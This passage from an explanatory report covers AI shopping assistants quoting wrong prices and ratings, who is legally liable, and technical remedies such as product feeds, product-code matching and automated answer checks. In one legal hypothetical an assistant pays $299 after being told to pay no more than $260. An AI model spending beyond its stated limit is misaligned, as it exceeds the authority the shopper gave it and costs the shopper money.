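OpenAI advises shoppers to confirm the final price with the merchant, and other companies warn that their assistants can make mistakes. A clear warning can help the company in court. If "this price may be out of date" appears beside the $199, the company can argue that a reasonable shopper would treat the price as provisional and so wasn't misled. It would also be harder for the shopper to prove, as Moffatt had to, that they reasonably relied on the information.

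The Munich court rejected a similar argument. Google's lawyers said users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overviews to newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

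But the court also noted that the overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable. A company that displays a prominent warning could try to argue that its case is different. That argument would be weaker for a company that warned people only on a help page, or that also advertised its shopping information as accurate, as Google has done.

A warning may prevent someone from being misled, whereas terms of use are meant to remove the rights of someone who was. New Zealand's Fair Trading Act allows contracting out of its protections only in deals between businesses, so OpenAI couldn't rely on a clause that made a New Zealand shopper give up those rights. The CMA's guidance also treats disclosing limitations as an addition to accurate results, not a replacement for them.

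There seems to be no ruling on a warning printed beside an assistant's price. A warning is more likely to protect the company from a claim over one outdated price than from a regulator's case about errors it knew of and didn't fix.

### Who answers for a false rating?

Sellers who post fake reviews are the easiest to penalise. In August 2026 a New Zealand court ordered Brand Developers, which trades as The TV Shop, to pay NZ$1,104,000 for conduct that included staff posting favourable reviews without revealing where they worked. News Wire reports that the case didn't involve AI, but the Commerce Commission's new guidance applies the same law to AI-generated reviews and ratings that don't reflect real customers' experiences.

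It is harder to decide whether the company behind an assistant is legally responsible for repeating such reviews. British law goes furthest, because its rules on reviews also cover information derived from them, which could include a star rating or an AI summary. If so, the company would have to take reasonable steps to keep fake reviews from distorting its answers. OpenAI openly says that it doesn't verify reviews, but saying so might not count as a reasonable step.

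In the EU, more depends on how the assistant describes the reviews. "Buyers give it 4.6 stars" implies that real buyers wrote them, and the directive requires reasonable checks to support that claim. "The maker's website shows 4.6 stars" is safer for the company and more informative for the shopper.

### When the assistant has already paid

Suppose an assistant quotes a shopper $249 for the Tarn 2, the shopper asks it to buy one, and it pays $299. If the checkout price was $299, the shop has misled nobody. In almost every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract. The shop can therefore probably keep the $299.

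Shoppers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without having to prove who was at fault. The United States and New Zealand have no general right to cancel ordinary online orders, so shoppers there may depend on the shop's return policy.

The remaining question is whether the assistant's company owes the shopper the extra $50. In *You can't blame the AI*, Heaton (2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it. That principle is easy to apply to Air Canada, which put the chatbot on its own website. With a shopping agent, the deployer could be the shopper, who gave the order, or the company that built and runs the agent.

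A purchase may bind the shopper to the shop and still leave the company providing the assistant responsible to the shopper for a service that went wrong. The CMA's comparison with an employee supports holding the company responsible. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the guidance, lists making payments among the things AI agents can do on their own.

A clear instruction would strengthen the shopper's claim against the company behind the assistant. If the shopper wrote "pay no more than $260" and the assistant paid $299, it plainly exceeded its authority. If the shopper wrote only "buy it", the company can argue that the assistant did as it was told. The shop would probably keep the money in both cases, because it had no way of knowing what the shopper had told the assistant. No court seems to have ruled on such a purchase.

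An ordinary shopper is unlikely to bring the first case over an assistant's wrong price, because few people would sue over $50. Consumer Protection warns that the Commerce Commission can't investigate every complaint or resolve individual disputes, and the Commission says in its *Q&As* from a 2025 webinar that the Fair Trading Act deals with conduct only after it has occurred. The first decision is more likely to come from a case brought by a regulator with thousands of examples, or by a shop that has lost many sales.

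## What makes the answers more accurate?

Seven remedies could make AI assistants' prices and ratings more accurate, but each leaves some errors. The most useful pair is probably reopening the seller's page just before answering and having a program, rather than the language model, copy the price into the answer. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of the seven would lower the error rate of ChatGPT, Gemini or another commercial assistant. The evidence comes mostly from simulated shops and from OpenAI's and Google's rules for sellers.

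| Remedy | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Product feeds from shops | Misread pages, unreadable prices | Missing shops, sellers' own mistakes |
| Opening the seller's page again | Stale prices | Wrong product, cheaper offers elsewhere |
| Matching by product code | Wrong model or version | Wrong codes, used goods with the same code |
| Storing seller, region and time with the price | Wrong seller or country, hidden age | Prices that vary from person to person |
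| Copying figures by program | Invented or altered figures | Mistakes already in the record |
| Checking claims against sources | Misattribution, unsupported claims | Sources that are wrong themselves |
| Abstaining | Guesses | Needless refusals |

### What a product feed fixes

When a shop sends its prices in a product feed, the assistant's software doesn't have to work out which number on a page is the price. Feeds also make ratings clearer, because OpenAI asks shops that send a star rating to send the number of reviews too, and both must cover the same reviews.

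Other rules can leave old prices in place. Shops can't schedule the end of a sale in OpenAI's feed, so ChatGPT may keep quoting the sale price until the next file arrives. Google accepts start and end dates for sale prices, which avoids this delay.

OpenAI's *Overview*, a guide to delivering feeds, explains that OpenAI keeps a product's last record for up to 14 days after the product goes missing from the shop's file. This stops products from vanishing from ChatGPT when part of a file arrives late. But if a shop sells its last Tarn 2, our invented headphones, for $199 and removes them from the file, the offer could stay in OpenAI's records for two more weeks. To prevent this, the shop has to leave the headphones in the file and mark them as ineligible for search.

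Feeds also contain sellers' mistakes. OpenAI warns that it may not reject every invalid value, and a format check can't catch a price typed as 24.90 instead of 249.00. Units are also easy to mix up. In a sample checkout record in OpenAI's documentation from July 2026, the tax on an order is 30 in one place and 0.30 in another, presumably because one figure is in cents and the other in dollars.

Product feeds cover only the shops that send them. Shopify sends them for its merchants, but other shops have to prepare a file and, according to OpenAI's *Submit product feeds*, verify their identity before uploading it. Some shops won't do this, and one of them may have the lowest price. ChatGPT can look for missing products in other retail and public web sources, but those have the problems that feeds avoid.

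### How Google checks sellers' prices

For more than a decade, Google has compared the prices that sellers submit in their feeds with those on their pages. Google's crawler visits a product's page and looks for the submitted price, according to *How to fix*, Google's help page about mismatched prices. If the prices differ, Google may stop showing the product, and it can suspend the seller's account. The crawler returns over the next few hours or days, and Google restores the product if the prices match.

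Google can also correct prices automatically. If a seller submits $4 but the page shows $3, Google changes its listing to $3. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords PLAs Automatic Item Updates* (2014) reported that merchants who tried this feature had 50% fewer products blocked over prices. That figure came from Google and counts blocked products, not wrong prices. Google's *Allow Merchant Center to update product information automatically* still describes the feature as a fix for temporary problems with a small percentage of a shop's products.

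Google's *2021 Merchant Center product data specification update* (2021) announced that, from April 2021, account reviews would also look for products that cost more at checkout than in the seller's feed. This should catch a shop that advertises headphones at $249 and then charges $269.

People at Google also review prices by hand. Google's *How to fix* page on inaccurate prices lists the mistakes that sellers commonly make:

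- A sale has ended, but the feed still contains the sale price.
- The feed contains the price of one version, but the link opens the page on another.
- The feed gives the price of one item, but buyers have to order at least ten.
- The price on the page changes with the visitor's location, browser or device, which Google tells shops to avoid.

These checks can miss prices that a script adds to the page, so Google may report an error even though shoppers see the right price.

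Google's help pages describe these checks for advertisements and ordinary product listings, and don't mention AI answers. The same product database also supplies AI answers, so the checks should make those more accurate too. But Google AI Mode quoted wrong prices in Keetrax's Black Friday test. An AI answer can take its price from an article or an old page that never went through the checks. OpenAI's published rules don't appear to include a similar comparison of feeds with pages.

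### Are structured connections better than web pages?

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared four ways for AI agents to get information from shops. The researchers, at the University of Mannheim, built four simulated shops with 4,421 offers for computer parts and other electronics. The offers came from real web pages collected in October 2024. Agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 4 then attempted 91 shopping tasks through each of these interfaces:

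- **Web pages:** The agent clicks links and fills in forms, as a person would.
- **Search:** The agent queries a search engine that has stored the text of all four shops' pages.
- **MCP:** The agent requests product records directly from each shop through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Each shop uses its own format for the records.
- **NLWeb:** The agent asks each shop a question in ordinary language, and all the shops return records with the same labels.

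The main score was F1, as in *ShoppingComp*, so an agent loses points both for wrong offers and for right ones that it misses. These are the averages for the four models:

| Interface | F1, all tasks | F1, finding the cheapest product | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.67 | 0.61 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Search | 0.77 | 0.68 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 0.75 | 0.63 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
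| NLWeb | 0.76 | 0.60 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

Structured connections were much faster and cheaper than browsing. They also raised F1 scores from 0.77 to at least 0.90 when the task named a specific product. But they hardly helped agents find the cheapest product.

GPT-5, which did best overall, returned exactly the right offers in 75% of the cheapest-product tasks when it browsed web pages, 72% with search, 69% with MCP and 65% with NLWeb. There were only 26 such tasks, so the gap between the best and worst results is less than three tasks. The differences in time and cost were much clearer. GPT-5 took 465 seconds and cost 37 cents per task with web pages, compared with 60 seconds and 9 cents with NLWeb.

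One of these tasks asked for the cheapest new white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage. The agent had to find every matching offer and then pick the cheapest, and it could fail at either stage. The researchers examined the errors of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 by hand, leaving out the browsing agents, and found that most of the wrong products were near misses, such as a special edition instead of the standard version or an offer that cost slightly more than the cheapest one. In several cases an agent treated "more than" as "equal to". Steiner and colleagues suggest a simple automatic check of prices and specifications before the agent answers.

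The companies have since released much better models, so these scores are probably too low for today's agents. The experiment also leaves out stale prices, since the simulated shops sold from a fixed set of offers. On the real web, the search engine's stored pages would go out of date, and it would lose some of its advantage.

### Checking the price, the product and the seller

If an assistant opens the seller's page just before it answers, the price is seconds old instead of hours or days, so it is less likely to have changed. The browsing agents in the Mannheim experiment took about 23 steps and 281 seconds per task in one of the paper's averages, or about 12 seconds per step. Opening one more page would add little time, provided the assistant rechecks only the prices it is about to quote. The method fails if the shop blocks automated visitors.

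OpenAI's protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT includes this kind of check. The shop's own system calculates the price, tax and total, and OpenAI's payment request limits how much the shop can charge. This protects buyers whose assistant quoted too low a price.

A current price is no use if it belongs to the wrong product. The GTIN, the number in a barcode, is the best protection against such mix-ups because the Tarn 2 and the Tarn 2 Lite have different ones. Its last digit also helps software catch typing errors, including any single wrong digit. Starting with the second-to-last digit and moving left, the software multiplies the digits alternately by 3 and 1 and adds the results. Adding the last digit to this sum must give a multiple of 10. In OpenAI's example, 09506000134352, the sum is 78, so the last digit is 2.

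The rule can't detect a valid code on the wrong product, such as the Lite's code on a shop's listing for the Tarn 2. A refurbished pair may have the same code as a new one, so software also has to compare the condition. If a shop leaves the code out, software can use the maker's part number instead.

*TRACE* (2026), a system for completing shops' catalogues, checks claims by searching for the product's brand, part number, name and, where available, barcode number. If it finds only a similar version of the product, it marks the claim "unverified" instead of right or wrong. A shopping assistant with this rule wouldn't quote the Lite's $149 as the price of the Tarn 2.

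The assistant should also store each price with its seller, country and the time it was last checked. It could then avoid comparing prices in US dollars with prices in Canadian dollars, and recheck any price more than an hour old. A shopper who reopened Monday's chat on Friday would see that the prices were from Monday. OpenAI's feed has fields for the seller, currency and country but doesn't appear to have one for when the shop last confirmed the price. OpenAI could record when each file arrives, but that wouldn't show whether a price in the file was already out of date.

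### Keeping the model away from the figures

A language model can write the wrong price even when the right one is in its input. To prevent this, developers can have the model write a placeholder, such as "the price in record 17", which a program replaces with the stored figure. The model can still choose the wrong record, and the program will insert the stored price even if it is outdated.

*MACS* (2026), a design for shopping assistants, applies a similar idea to the search. A program looks up products in the shop's database and enforces strict requirements such as a maximum price. Because the model can reach products only through this program, the paper concludes that the model can't invent what the catalogue contains. But it could still invent product details if it writes the answer itself.

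*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* tested eight open models of moderate size as they helped simulated customers shop from a catalogue of 10,000 products. All eight could look up the prices, which never changed, yet 1.1% to 4.5% of the numbers they stated about price, stock and the basket were wrong. If an answer contained ten such numbers and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 10% to 37%.

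Arithmetic is also better done by a program. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning, on putting together baskets of products within a budget and choosing the best coupons. The share of answers that reported all the required prices, discounts and totals correctly ranged from 45.0% to 94.8%.

When Qwen3.6-27B reasoned for longer, it reported all the figures correctly in 62% of its answers, down from 81%. It also used the calculator less, 1.2 times per task instead of 4.2, and made more calculation errors. The other models mostly improved with extended reasoning, so requiring the calculator makes more sense than avoiding extended reasoning.

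### Checking the finished answer

Software can also check an answer after the model has written it. In the test with eight models, the checker split each answer into claims. A program then compared the numbers with the catalogue and the basket, and checked whether the actions the assistant reported, such as adding an item to the basket, had happened. Another model checked descriptions, such as whether a jacket was waterproof. Between 5% and 25% of the descriptions lacked support, far more than the share of wrong numbers.

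Checking descriptions is harder because a model has to judge them. *PACEShop* (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, planted one to four faults in 18,100 of 22,625 shopping answers. Models with ordinary instructions were fairly good at telling good answers from bad ones but often couldn't identify the fault. Two standard methods scored 0.40 and 0.50 out of 1 on claims that lacked evidence, while the researchers' own method, which requires the model to name the fault and its location, scored 0.62.

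Checking figures is much easier when the correct values are available. In *ComboShoppingBench*, a program calculated the correct prices and totals, and a model compared the answer with them. Three models each agreed with human experts on 113 of 114 of these comparisons, though the experts checked only 30 answers, all from one model. The result suggests that a shopping assistant should give its checker the stored price instead of asking it whether a price looks plausible.

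If the check fails, or there is no price to check, the assistant should not state a price. *RealWorldShop* (2026) instructs its shopping agent not to invent prices and to admit uncertainty when the catalogue is incomplete. Such instructions only partly prevent guessing. The placeholder method is safer because, if no price is stored, the program has nothing to insert and can write "no price found" instead.

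*TRACE* also penalizes excessive caution. Its checker accepts a reasonable "not found" but counts it as a mistake if the value was clearly available. An assistant can also give a partial answer, such as "The maker's page wouldn't open. Its price on Tuesday was $249," which is more useful than a refusal and more honest than "$249" alone.

### A better answer about the Tarn 2

Suppose a shopper asks about the Tarn 2 and an assistant answers, "$249, 4.6 stars." Both figures are correct, but the shopper can't tell what they refer to. With the remedies above, the answer could be:

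"The maker's US shop lists a new black Tarn 2 at $249 before tax and delivery (checked today at 3:10 p.m.). Buyers on that site rate it 4.6 out of 5, based on 2,140 reviews of all colours."

A link to the product's page would follow each sentence. Every added detail has a source that software can record, and each makes a particular mistake easier to notice:

| Added detail | Source | Mistake it helps to reveal |
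|---|---|---|
| Maker's US shop | Seller and country stored with the price | A price from another shop or country |
| New, black | Product code and condition | A price for a refurbished pair or another version |
| Checked at 3:10 p.m. | Time when the software opened the page | A stale price |
| 2,140 reviews of all colours | Review count stored with the rating | A rating based on a handful of reviews |
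| Link | Address of the page that the software opened | A figure credited to the wrong source |

The longer answer still leaves out the connection fault that followed the September update. A careful assistant would add the marketplace's rating of 4.1 from 310 buyers, which reflects the fault. The full answer takes more space than "$249, 4.6 stars", but a product card could show those two figures in large type with the details below.

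### A short check for shoppers

Until assistants answer like this, shoppers have to look up the missing details themselves. For anything expensive, this routine covers the most likely errors:

1. Open the seller's own page and find the price. If the shop is unfamiliar, make sure it is genuine before paying.
2. Compare the exact model, size and condition with what you asked for. For a subscription, also check the plan and billing period.
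3. Open the pages of one or two shops that the assistant described as more expensive, since those prices may be wrong too.
4. Look at the number of reviews and read a few recent critical ones.
5. If the product is on sale, look up its price history on a comparison site.
6. Before paying, check the total with tax and delivery, and the return policy.

For a $20 cable, the second and last steps are enough.

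### Who should do the work?

Ben Pines of BeSeenByAI, the company that audited pricing pages, told The News International that brands, not AI companies, should fix wrong prices. He argued that brands can't wait for a solution, because language models by their nature sometimes draw on the wrong sources, even though the companies behind them are making progress. He advises brands to monitor the answers assistants give about their prices and to make sure AI crawlers can read their pricing pages.

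Pines's advice suits his company, but it has some support. Only the seller can say for certain what it charges, and in BeSeenByAI's test the assistants disagreed much less often when the price was clearly visible.

However, sellers can't fix most of what happens after an assistant has read their pages. Some of the errors in the same test involved another business with the same name, and a more readable pricing page might not have prevented them. Product.ai's results also suggest that AI companies could do much more. Product.ai asked every assistant the same questions, but the worst made costly errors four times as often as the best. If sellers' pages were the main problem, the assistants' results should have been more similar.

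Special connections for AI agents would also burden small shops. Steiner and colleagues point out that shops would have to build and maintain them, so these connections may not become widespread. In their experiment, a search engine that read ordinary pages did at least as well overall without extra work by the shops.

Google's system divides the work reasonably. Sellers must keep their feeds and pages consistent, while Google checks them, corrects some mistakes and blocks products whose prices don't match. AI companies could do the same. They should also be responsible for matching products, copying figures correctly and telling users when they have no price, because sellers don't control those steps.

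Google's system works partly because sellers would lose too much business if they disappeared from its listings. AI assistants' links bring shops little traffic for now, so a shop that ignored an AI company's rules would lose few visitors. AI companies may therefore have to do more of the checking themselves.
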